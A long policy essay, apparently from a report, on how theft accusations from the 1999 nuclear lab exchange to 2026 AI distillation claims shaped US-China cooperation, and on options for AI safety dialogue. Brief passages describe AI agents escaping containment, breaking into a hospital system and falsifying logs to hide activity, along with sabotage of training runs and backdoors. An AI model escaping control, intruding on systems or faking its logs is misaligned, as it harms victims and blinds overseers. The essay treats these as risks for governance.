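China made the first cancellations in February 1999. The institute that had run the nuclear tests said its planned work would have to wait for a better time, and the civilian nuclear institute postponed a visit by American officials. Sha Zukang, who headed arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, withdrew from a meeting at Sandia, telling his hosts that a Chinese official's presence at a weapons laboratory would inflame passions further. He was evidently worried about American politics, which fits the idea that accusations make cooperation risky for the people involved but doesn't suggest that he had begun to see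 arms control as a trap.

Hecker reports that US government agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contacts. The *New York Times* reported on 6 March that China had stolen nuclear secrets, and two days later the government announced that it had fired a Los Alamos scientist, later identified as Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The judge apologised for his treatment, though Hecker considers Lee's security violations egregious.

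Then, in May, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the war over Kosovo. Washington called the bombing a mistake, but Chinese state media rejected that explanation. On 10 May, according to RFE/RL (1999), China suspended high-level military contacts and postponed talks on weapons proliferation, arms control and human rights. Medeiros (2001), in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus*, says Beijing cancelled almost all talks with the United States on proliferation until July 2000.

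The bombing is therefore a serious rival explanation for the end of the laboratory exchange, but it can't explain the February cancellations, which came three months earlier. What happened to the other contacts also helps separate the two causes.

| Contact | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange with China's nuclear weapons laboratories | Cancellations from February 1999 | Never in its earlier form |
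| Safeguards work with the civilian nuclear institute | First postponement in February 1999 | A new demonstration in May 2005 |
| Government talks on arms control and proliferation | May 1999, after the bombing | Formal talks in July 2000 |
| Talks on human rights and military affairs | May 1999, after the bombing | Quietly, by April 2000 |
| Meetings with Stanford scholars and the US National Academies | Continued after the Cox Report | – |

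The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., China Quietly Rekindle Key Discussions* and later reports show that the government talks China stopped because of the embassy bombing were under way again within about 14 months. During the freeze, officials from the two countries met in Beijing to prepare for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The exchange between weapons laboratories, the contact most closely associated with the accusation, never recovered, although bombing an embassy is by most standards a worse offence than publishing an accusation.

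The comparison is imperfect because governments need arms control talks, whereas the exchange was small and depended on a few committed people. At its peak, it paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory. Official talks may also have been less active before the bombing than the table implies. The July 2000 round was the first formal one since November 1998, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-China Arms Talks Resume*.

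The two disputes also became linked. When the public version of the Cox Report came out in May, China said the Americans had made up the spying charge to draw attention away from the embassy bombing, RFE/RL reported. In a Chinese reply titled *Read Cox report for early summer fiction* (1999), a defence researcher pointed to the committee's use of words like "may" and "could". The bombing may well have made the exchange harder to repair, but the accusation seems the likelier reason that it stopped, and is certainly why it stopped first.

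### What it took to restart

By late 2003 relations between the two governments were good, and Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, wrote to propose resuming technical cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Brooks got the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", because officials still believed, because of the Cox Report, that only China had gained. He tried several times in 2005 and 2006, then told Hecker that the Chinese would just have to get over it.

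Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons academy, explained to Hecker why the general wouldn't give way. Ordinary Chinese people had known little about the country's weapons programme until the Chinese media reported the accusations, which many believed. The scientists who had built China's bombs and missiles found that even friends and relatives seemed to think they had copied the Americans. The government tried to restore their reputations by giving them well-publicised medals.

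Hecker heard this in private conversations and had helped create the exchange, so he is hardly neutral. But in another account, too, the accusation still mattered to China many years later. In Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014), Lora Saalman, a specialist on Asian security, said that some American officials wanted to resume the exchange but that China had long been reluctant and had previously demanded an official apology.

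Injured pride of this kind could easily affect AI safety talks. The American advisory of September 2026 implied that Chinese engineers owe their best-known work to American models, and the same engineers would have to explain their models in any serious technical exchange on safety. They may take the accusation more personally than Chinese diplomats, who can treat it as part of the job, and may remember it after the governments have moved on. There is no direct evidence yet that Chinese AI engineers have reacted this way.

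Much of the practical work restarted through civilian institutions. American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved the security of radioactive material at 11 facilities near venues for the 2008 Beijing Olympics. The weapons scientists mostly did not take part, and the Chinese side was told not to use the term "lab-to-lab". Hecker says the work significantly improved security at China's civilian sites, but the Americans don't know how much of it the military sites adopted, because they had lost their direct contacts there. AI dialogues could similarly lose their engineers, even if professors kept attending.

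Some Americans thought losing the exchange was acceptable. Michael Auslin of the American Enterprise Institute told Nextgov that restarting it was "a terrible idea" because China might learn how the United States protects its nuclear sites. Saalman also thought the proposals then under discussion would benefit China more than the United States. But the Americans had learned a lot from their contacts too. Yanliang Pan notes in *The Foreign Service Journal* that visitors saw the geology and depth of China's test tunnels, which later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. Three of the five Americans who visited the test site in 1990 worked in or with intelligence.

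Accusations of theft later also affected civilian nuclear cooperation. In 2018 the US government heavily restricted nuclear exports to China, citing both technology theft and possible military use. The restrictions ended a plan by TerraPower, Bill Gates's reactor company, to build its first reactor of a new type in China. Because theft was only one of the reasons and the government imposed legal restrictions, the case is weak evidence of the effect of accusations alone. Unofficial contacts again lasted longer than official ones. According to NTI (2026), strategic competition has derailed government work on nuclear security, but experts from both countries have met several times since 2018, including in July 2026.

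### The hacking dispute of 2014 and 2015

On 19 May 2014, the US Justice Department charged five officers of a Chinese military unit in Shanghai with breaking into the computers of American companies and a trade union. The victims included the nuclear reactor builder Westinghouse and the steelmaker US Steel. The officers were unlikely ever to appear in an American court, so the indictment served mainly as a detailed public accusation. China denied the charges and the same day suspended the two governments' joint working group on cyber issues, which had first met less than a year earlier.

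Beijing had shut down an official dialogue over an accusation and criminal charges, without any sanctions on companies. That counts against the view that only sanctions endanger talks. But China chose the dialogue that dealt with hacking and left others alone, and senior officials from the two countries still held their main annual talks in Beijing that July. The nearest equivalent in 2026 would have been suspending the AI dialogue over distillation, which Beijing didn't do.

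In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from stolen secrets. In late August, a few weeks before Xi's first state visit to Washington, the American press reported that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate for several days. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also set up a hotline and a regular ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, and the US government held back the sanctions.

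This is the best evidence that pressure over theft can produce an agreement. The threat was specific, Xi badly wanted a successful visit, and Washington could drop its threat without changing any other policy. The two governments got a more senior dialogue than the one they had lost, but it first met in December 2015, more than a year and a half after they lost the old one.

It is harder to say whether China kept its promise. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported on 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It had counted 262 successful break-ins by these groups since early 2013, and their frequency had fallen steeply. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and American government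 action. The indictment came at about the time the decline began and may have contributed, but other things that might explain it happened around then too. FireEye could also count only the break-ins it detected, so its count could have fallen because hackers became more careful.

American officials later said that China had broken the agreement. The US Trade Representative made this accusation in a 2018 report that the Trump administration used to justify tariffs. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said China was well outside the agreement's limits. The next month prosecutors charged two men who they said had worked with China's main civilian intelligence service to steal business secrets. Some of the hacking may have moved from the army to that service. The agreement may have reduced commercial hacking for a time, but didn't end it.

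The 2015 agreement dealt with the hacking that Washington was complaining about, not a danger to both countries, so it can't show that two governments in a dispute over theft will cooperate on AI safety. It is a better model for negotiating over distillation, though it may work less well there than it did for hacking. China had always denied hacking companies for profit, so Xi could promise not to do it without admitting anything. But the Chinese commerce ministry openly defends distillation as normal practice, so an agreement would have to forbid something narrower, such as the use of false accounts. Chinese regulators reportedly said in private that they were open to acting against real theft.

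### What investigations did to scientists

The nuclear and hacking cases are single events, and other things were happening at the same time. Studies of scientists have larger samples. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began asking universities about researchers who might have hidden foreign funding or posts. That November the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage that also led to prosecutions of academics. Many of the academic cases concerned undisclosed ties to China and didn't allege theft. The department ended the initiative in February 2022, after critics complained that it encouraged suspicion of people of Chinese descent.

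Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts, Ye Wang and Eddie Yang studied the NIH investigations in a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They followed the publications of more than 113,000 scientists in the United States from 2010 to 2021, comparing those who had worked with colleagues in China before the investigations with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. A general decline in foreign collaboration should have affected both groups.

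After 2018, the scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive than the comparison group. The difference was clearer when the researchers accounted for how often the papers were cited. It was also larger in fields that had received more NIH money and had worked more with China, as one would expect if the investigations were responsible. Most of these scientists were never investigated, but seeing what happened to colleagues was apparently enough to change their behavior. In interviews, scientists said they had become more cautious about working with China.

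The pandemic complicates the result because China kept its borders closed longer than most countries, which would have hurt people with Chinese collaborators more than people with European ones. The trade war and tighter visa rules also began at about the same time as the investigations. The comparison with other international scientists doesn't remove these influences, because they too applied specifically to China.

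Between December 2021 and March 2022, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent working at American universities. Of these, 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had previously won federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. There was no comparison group or earlier survey to compare these results with. People who felt threatened may also have been more willing to answer, and anti-Asian violence during the pandemic gave them other reasons to feel unsafe.

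Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied the effect in China by comparing Chinese researchers who had previously written papers with Americans to similar researchers who had written with Europeans. After the China Initiative began, the average quality of the first group's papers and co-authors fell relative to the second group's. This suggests that Chinese researchers lost American partners and couldn't fully replace them. The comparison doesn't show which side ended the collaborations.

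Measurements for AI research are much cruder. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors had roughly quadrupled since 2010 and was still the highest for any two countries. But the number grew by only about 2% from 2020 to 2021, the slowest rate since 2010. The index had no comparison group, and the pandemic could explain much of the slowdown. The figures also end long before the accusations of distillation began.

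All these studies measure what happened when agencies opened investigations that put people's grants, jobs or freedom at risk. A speech or a White House memorandum carries no such penalty, so its effect is probably smaller. The studies are more relevant to what could happen if Washington began investigating researchers who attend AI dialogues, or if it put more Chinese companies on the Entity List.

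Nobody has yet made a similar comparison for the accusations of 2026. The September advisory would allow one, because the agencies named six Chinese companies and left out others. Researchers could count how often engineers at the named companies write papers or sign statements with Americans before and after September, and compare the change with that at companies the agencies didn't name. Papers take months to write and publish, so the results wouldn't mean much before late 2027.

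## Ways to pursue security and cooperation together

In 1999, suspicions of spying centred on the same laboratories as the work on nuclear safety, and that work ended. Several American analysts think cooperation on AI safety can avoid this outcome. They want Washington to guard its models as strictly as it likes while still working with Beijing on safety, and most of them would refuse to give up either in exchange for the other.

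### Talks without a bargain

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), published the day after American officials accused Moonshot. He wants each government to reduce the dangers of its own country's models for its own security, whatever the other does. The two sides would meet to learn from each other rather than to exchange promises. An accusation of theft could still sour these meetings, but neither side would have a deal to break in protest.

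The Americans could explain how they test whether a model can invent a new pathogen or deliberately escape its operators' control. The Chinese could explain how they run compulsory registration and testing of models without slowing their industry much. Governments would handle the sensitive subjects, and unofficial Track II meetings could cover the rest. If technical exchanges seemed too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

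Some safety methods also make a model more capable. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a method that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. These numbers are only illustrative. If ten such methods each cut the risk by a quarter and their effects multiply, about 6% of the original risk remains (0.75¹⁰), while capability rises by about 22% (1.02¹⁰). Most people would accept that, but nobody can measure "25% safer", and a security official may suspect that the 2% is really 10%, in which case ten methods would multiply capability by 2.6.

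Either government could describe careful testing without doing any. Sheehan replies that people who have worked seriously on a risk talk about it differently from people who haven't, so the Americans would learn whether their counterparts understand the danger, though not whether they will act on it. This argument is convincing for a meeting of specialists, but much less so for one between a treasury secretary and a vice-premier. Sheehan also concedes that the approach may not be enough.

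In their Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander adopt his idea and describe how they would organise the talks. Technical experts from government agencies would meet often and contact each other between meetings about anything urgent. They would start with hacking, weapons of mass destruction and unreliable AI output that could damage infrastructure. The talks would exclude export controls, limits on open-source models and Chinese access to American models. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a precedent. They say the two governments negotiated when and how to announce it, but neither made its own policy depend on the other's.

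Leaving out the subjects Beijing cares about most may not work, since Chinese officials raised export controls in Geneva regardless of what the Americans had planned. An article on China-US Focus says that official dialogue tends to stall over restrictions and sanctions. Kimmel answers that the two governments already discuss export controls in economic channels and should keep them there. That answer became weaker in September, when the governments held their first exchange on AI inside the trade talks, so separating the subjects now would require separate officials.

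### A more ambitious list

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, wanted the September talks to deal with slowing AI development. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed five results:

- an emergency line for urgent safety concerns
- a shared definition of the "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
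- a working group on how to slow down, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that developers should publish research on alignment and on controlling AI models
- a statement by the two presidents on the danger of losing control of AI

The think tank took the phrase "genuine security threat" from a post by China's state broadcaster, and read the post as a signal of Beijing's conditions. In it, the broadcaster asked Washington to distinguish such threats from mere technological competition, and to show that any rules would also bind American companies. The definition could determine whether distillation counts as a security threat or as competition. Beijing would surely call it competition, while American officials say it gives China's armed forces better AI.

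The Americans would start the discussion by briefing the Chinese on the Hugging Face break-in and taking questions. The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing would listen, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. It suspects that Chinese leaders fear a reckless American lab more than they fear their own companies, which they believe they control.

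The think tank's boldest proposal is for American laboratories to publish safety research even if China publishes nothing, because Chinese developers could then build the safeguards into open-weight models that people use everywhere. The proposal covers only alignment and control research, and the think tank defends American vigilance over other technology.

However, some alignment research also produces better products. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind the raters prefer. This makes the model easier to steer and more useful to its owner. The think tank's claim that better alignment gives no lasting competitive advantage is therefore too sweeping. Laboratories could publish selectively. Guest and Williams suggest methods that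 do less to improve a product, such as detecting when a system behaves unusually or discouraging it from seeking influence.

The September summit produced an incident channel and a regular dialogue, which are close to the first item and part of the third. The published texts contain neither the definition nor the declaration on research. The think tank asked Washington to keep its complaint about distillation and China's complaint about chips from taking up all the time in the talks, but didn't ask it to withdraw its own complaint.

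### Model theft as a subject for talks

Triolo would put the theft dispute on the agenda. Brookings quotes him as saying the dialogue could become a "crisis management mechanism" in which the two governments set red lines on several dangers, including model theft. Each government might promise not to steal the weights of the other country's frontier models, and might share its evidence when it accuses the other of a break-in.

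MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious for the early talks. It could also repeat the weakness of the 2015 agreement on hacking, which banned theft only when a government meant to help its companies. Kimmel notes that neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A ban on copying frontier weights for any purpose would avoid that problem, but it would also forbid American spies from copying Chinese models, and Washington may not want to give that up.

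A mutual promise not to steal model weights still looks more achievable than one not to distill models, because Beijing openly defends distillation but has not publicly defended stealing weights. Chinese officials have reportedly considered punishing leaks of AI technology, so they also have secrets to protect. But as long as Chinese companies publish most of their best weights, Beijing would gain less from the promise than Washington would.

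### Why both countries might want secure weights

If a criminal gang steals a model that can design a virus, China is in as much danger as the United States. This is the simplest argument for treating the security of model weights as a common interest, and some evidence suggests that people in both countries accepted it before the current dispute. In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared policy and company documents collected by April 2024 and found common ground on preventing the theft of weights and on the danger from non-state actors. Wang likewise expected talks on fighting crime and terrorism to achieve more than talks on defence, in *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, an article by Tsinghua researchers.

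After the May summit, Bessent said the two countries would agree on practices to keep non-state actors from getting hold of AI models. Chinese leaders also speak of the danger from AI itself. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's call in July to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and a Chinese ambassador who told the UN in 2023 that people must be able to stop AI at critical moments. MIRI, a Californian institute that has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, chose these statements because they are encouraging. Such statements are only weak evidence of what Beijing would agree to.

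The second argument is that agreed limits are hard to enforce if anyone can steal the models. Suppose both governments promise that no company will release a model able to design a pandemic virus. An American company could keep that promise, but the model would still become public if a thief published its weights. The IDAIS scientists wanted some red lines to require the shutdown of every copy of a system, but nobody can shut down a copy without knowing where it is.

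Neither argument covers a model whose weights its maker has published, because those weights can no longer be protected from theft. An agreement on security would also need an agreement on which models are too dangerous to publish, and that would burden Chinese companies more than American ones. Yao and Zhang have signed a statement in favour of delaying such releases, but Beijing has promoted open models as one of China's contributions to the world.

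The two countries could also write standards together without showing each other their defences. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests joint standards for protecting model weights, including ways for an outsider to check a company's precautions without seeing the weights. Countries have long agreed on standards for encryption while keeping their own systems secret. American officials could object that better standards would also help Chinese companies keep American spies out. An official who thinks terrorists are the greater danger would accept that trade-off.

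### Deterrence beside non-proliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, accept that China will be able to spy on American laboratories. They describe a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which any country that tries to dominate the world with AI must expect rivals to sabotage the project. A rival might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then attack a data centre's power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

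Alongside this threat, the two powers would cooperate to keep chips and weights from terrorists. The three writers compare this to how the United States, to protect itself, helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. They want laboratories to defend against well-funded terrorists and disloyal staff, but not against the most capable states. They argue that the higher standard could take years to reach and would drive away many of the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They also want countries to agree never to publish the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills.

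The two countries would learn about each other through spying and perhaps inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI inspector that examines a rival's data centre and reports only whether it follows the rules, so no human visitor learns anything else.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence by sabotage risks military escalation. If companies made their projects very resistant to hacking and sabotage, governments could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Strict security against China therefore conflicts with deterrence by sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues would address this by leaving data centres somewhat vulnerable, building them far from cities and agreeing on the steps of escalation. Washington, however, has been telling companies to tighten security to keep Chinese spies out.

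A government that prepares to sabotage its rival's data centres, as the plan proposes, would also make an incident channel less useful, because it would find it hard to persuade the rival that a particular cyberattack was an accident.

### Which subjects leak least

Fears of leaks are easier to manage once people specify what might leak. Guest and Williams distinguish information about how to build a more powerful system from information about how powerful a country's systems already are, which could help a rival decide where to attack or how hard to compete. Cooperation can also create openings for sabotage, for example if one side hides a backdoor (a secret means of access) in software that both will use.

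Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of safety work for such dangers:

| Area of work | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written protocols, such as a common definition of an incident | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification, such as proving how much computing a company used | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
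| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the safest area for cooperation because they put into writing what both sides already know. Verification carries more risk, since an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips will also see its security systems. Researchers have proposed developing the verification software in public and paying people to find backdoors in it.

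Testing is riskier because testers look for the most harmful things a model can do, and a technique that draws out a model's full abilities can also improve it. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" helped testers and later became part of some products. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or hacking also use specialist knowledge that governments keep secret.

This matters for the official talks because Bessent, Sheehan and the two Brookings writers all expected an exchange on testing. Officials could reduce the risk by discussing who tests a model, when, and what happens if it fails, while leaving out the test questions and techniques. Guest and Williams would go into technical detail on one kind of test, which checks for abilities that would help an AI system evade human oversight. The United States made a similar division in the early 1960s, when it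 shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because Americans could explain the device without revealing how the weapon worked.

The ratings are the judgements of 22 researchers, none of them at a Chinese institution. Chinese security officials might rank the subjects differently. In 1996 they refused to share earthquake-style data that seemed harmless to the Americans. The low-risk subjects also aren't the most valuable. When Kimmel polled former officials and people from Track II and AI safety, the subjects that scored best on feasibility and value together included chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls and non-state actors. Detailed discussion of those threats or of biosecurity controls would involve the secrets that Bucknall and colleagues worry about most.

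Siddiqui and colleagues' choice of topics is another reason for caution. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, an Oxford Martin School report on the same research, says they excluded subjects that seemed too sensitive or tied to existing tensions. In 2024 they could still treat the theft of model weights as common ground, but after two more years of accusations, a similar study might exclude it.

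These leaks are different from distillation, which requires collecting an American model's answers through accounts with the model's provider. A company can get those accounts without any safety meeting, so cancelling the meetings would not stop distillation.

### What an incident report could contain

An invented case shows how much two governments could share. An American company is testing an unreleased AI agent when the agent escapes onto the internet and breaks into the appointments system of a hospital in Chengdu. This would fit Triolo's view, reported by VOA, that an agent's unauthorised access to systems in the other country is a likely reason for using the incident channel. The first message might contain the following:

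| Question | What the report contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The times, the network addresses the agent used and the systems it reached | The design of the test |
| Is it over? | Whether the company has stopped the agent and whether copies may still be running | The layout of the company's data centres |
| How can the hospital protect itself? | Traffic to block, files to remove and the software flaw the agent used | Other flaws the agent can exploit |
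| What kind of system was it? | An AI agent that can find and exploit flaws without help | The model's name, weights, training methods and test scores |
| Who can answer questions? | An official and a company engineer, both reachable at any hour | The names of other staff |

The Chinese wouldn't have to take all of this on trust, because the hospital's records would show when the agent arrived and what it changed. Those records would also help check the American company's own account, which might be wrong even if it is honest, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The company should state in its report how sure it is.

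The company could also divide its log into sections and send the Chinese side a hash of each one. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file would almost certainly produce a different code. The Chinese side couldn't read the log from the hashes, but if the company later showed them a section, they could compute its hash and check that it hadn't changed since the hashes were sent. A match wouldn't show that the log was accurate to begin with.

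The software flaw is the hardest item to share. If the Americans withhold it, attackers can break into the hospital's computers again, but if they reveal it, Chinese hackers could use it against other targets before anyone repairs the software. The Americans could tell the software's maker first and give the hospital a temporary way to block the attack. This would still reveal that an American laboratory has an agent capable of the attack, but the Chinese would learn much of that from the hospital's computers anyway.

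A report like this can't prove that the attack was an accident, because a government that had attacked deliberately could send the same message. It would be more believable if the sender had also reported earlier incidents that the other side hadn't noticed, since a government trying to hide its attacks has no reason to do that. The two governments would need to build this record by reporting small incidents before a large one happens. They would also need people on duty to take calls. Kimmel recalls that when the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart during the 2023 spy balloon crisis, the Chinese military did not connect the call.

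Chinese companies would sometimes have less to report, because a company that has published a model's weights may not know who is running an agent that causes damage.

### Three reasons for the same rule

Suppose Congress requires any company that trains a frontier model to keep the weights on isolated servers, have two people approve every copy and let outside experts try to break in once a year. The sponsors could defend this rule in three ways. Each defense would work differently abroad and might change how officials apply the rule.

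| Reason given | Dangers it draws attention to | Dangers it may neglect | How Beijing could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| China steals American models | Chinese hackers and pressure on staff with family in China | Criminals, other states and disloyal staff of other backgrounds | Protest, since copying the rule could look like accepting the charge |
| Any capable attacker might steal a model | Spies, criminals and insiders of every nationality | Damage by a model that nobody has stolen | Adopt a similar rule |
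| The model would be dangerous in anyone's hands | All thieves, careless use by the maker and a model that copies itself elsewhere | Secrets that are valuable but not dangerous | Adopt a similar rule, or object that it threatens open-weight models |

If officials think of the rule as protection against China, they will be tempted to screen staff by nationality. An American employee who believes AI should be free and wants to publish the weights would pass that screening. The rule might also lose support if relations with Beijing improved, even though criminals would want the weights as much as before.

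Citing the model's danger as the reason for a rule best fits the incidents of 2026, since in several of them the threat was an escaped AI agent rather than theft. It would also be the hardest reason to win support for, because the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan praised open models for their "geostrategic value", and a rule based on danger would apply to American open models as much as to Chinese ones. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration's unpublished system for vetting frontier models exempts Chinese open-weight models, so it restricts American models more than Chinese ones.

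The best justification for this rule seems to be the threat from all capable attackers. That justification is accurate, and Beijing could adopt the same rule without embarrassment. Beijing should also learn little about American motives from a rule that names no country, as in the earlier example of how Chinese officials might update their beliefs. This would no longer hold if US officials publicly said the rule was about China.

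### The case for naming China

One argument for naming China is that the companies and the three security agencies traced specific campaigns to specific Chinese companies. A provider trying to stop distillation needs to know which proxies those Chinese companies use, so a warning that mentioned only "malicious actors" would be less useful.

Deterrence also requires identifying who is responsible. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the distillers presumably knew they were breaking the rules and carried on because they faced almost no consequences. Besides the Entity List, it points to a 2022 law that requires the president to impose at least five of twelve kinds of sanction on foreigners who engage in serious trade secret theft. Washington, which first used the law in February 2026, must name specific targets and can't use it against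 "all capable attackers".

The political argument for naming China is that fear of China wins votes that other reasons don't. The House committee's unanimous approval of the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act fits this, but nobody has tested whether a bill that named no country would have won fewer votes. Members of Congress may also have liked the bill because it cost American companies nothing, whereas a rule requiring companies to guard their model weights would cost them money.

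The first two arguments support naming the companies responsible more than blaming China as a whole. IAPS recommends sanctions on named companies, which makes sense because a penalty needs an offender. It also recommends a general standard for defending against distillation, which any provider could use against any attacker. The same institute published Guest and Williams's list of safe subjects for dialogue, so its researchers have argued for both penalties and talks.

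The memo's legal case is weaker. The memo acknowledges that treating a model's combined outputs as a trade secret would be a new interpretation of the law, and that people disagree about how much distillation helps. Even with an exemption for dialogue, sanctions on the most important Chinese developers would also affect engineers whom the safety talks need.

### Objections to combining the two

American hawks object that talks themselves favour Beijing. In Kimmel's summary, China gives up little, and long negotiations delay changes it dislikes. The two sides may also agree on words they understand differently. When Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology from foreigners. Guest and Williams add that some American policymakers resent having to make concessions just to get a meeting.

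Hawks can cite September as an example, because if Washington held back its threatened sanctions to protect the summit, Beijing gained something just by agreeing to attend. Sheehan responds that the Americans should walk away from talks if Chinese officials only want looser chip controls, but a president who has announced a dialogue at a summit won't find that easy. Washington could protect itself better by deciding on sanctions regardless of when meetings are scheduled, though Beijing might then cancel some meetings.

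McGuire, a hawk who favours maximum pressure through export controls, still sees some value in talks. According to VOA, he told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks, although September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

Others would drop the theft claims. Chinese officials demand this, and David Sacks wanted the "Kimi Panic" to stop, although he was defending open-source competition rather than safety talks. There is a reasonable argument for dropping them. Lawyers doubt that distillation is theft, the word insults engineers whose help the Americans may need, and companies can justify guarding their weights without alleging theft. But if Washington said nothing about thousands of false accounts, the companies running them would have less reason to stop. Chinese officials also complained about American restrictions long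 before the campaign against distillation, so silence now might not win much trust.

Washington could drop the word "theft" but still object to false accounts and disguised access, name the companies responsible and raise the matter outside the safety talks. American officials would lose a powerful slogan, but the charge would be easier to prove. Beijing could also act on it more easily, because Chinese regulators could forbid false accounts without giving up their defence of distillation.
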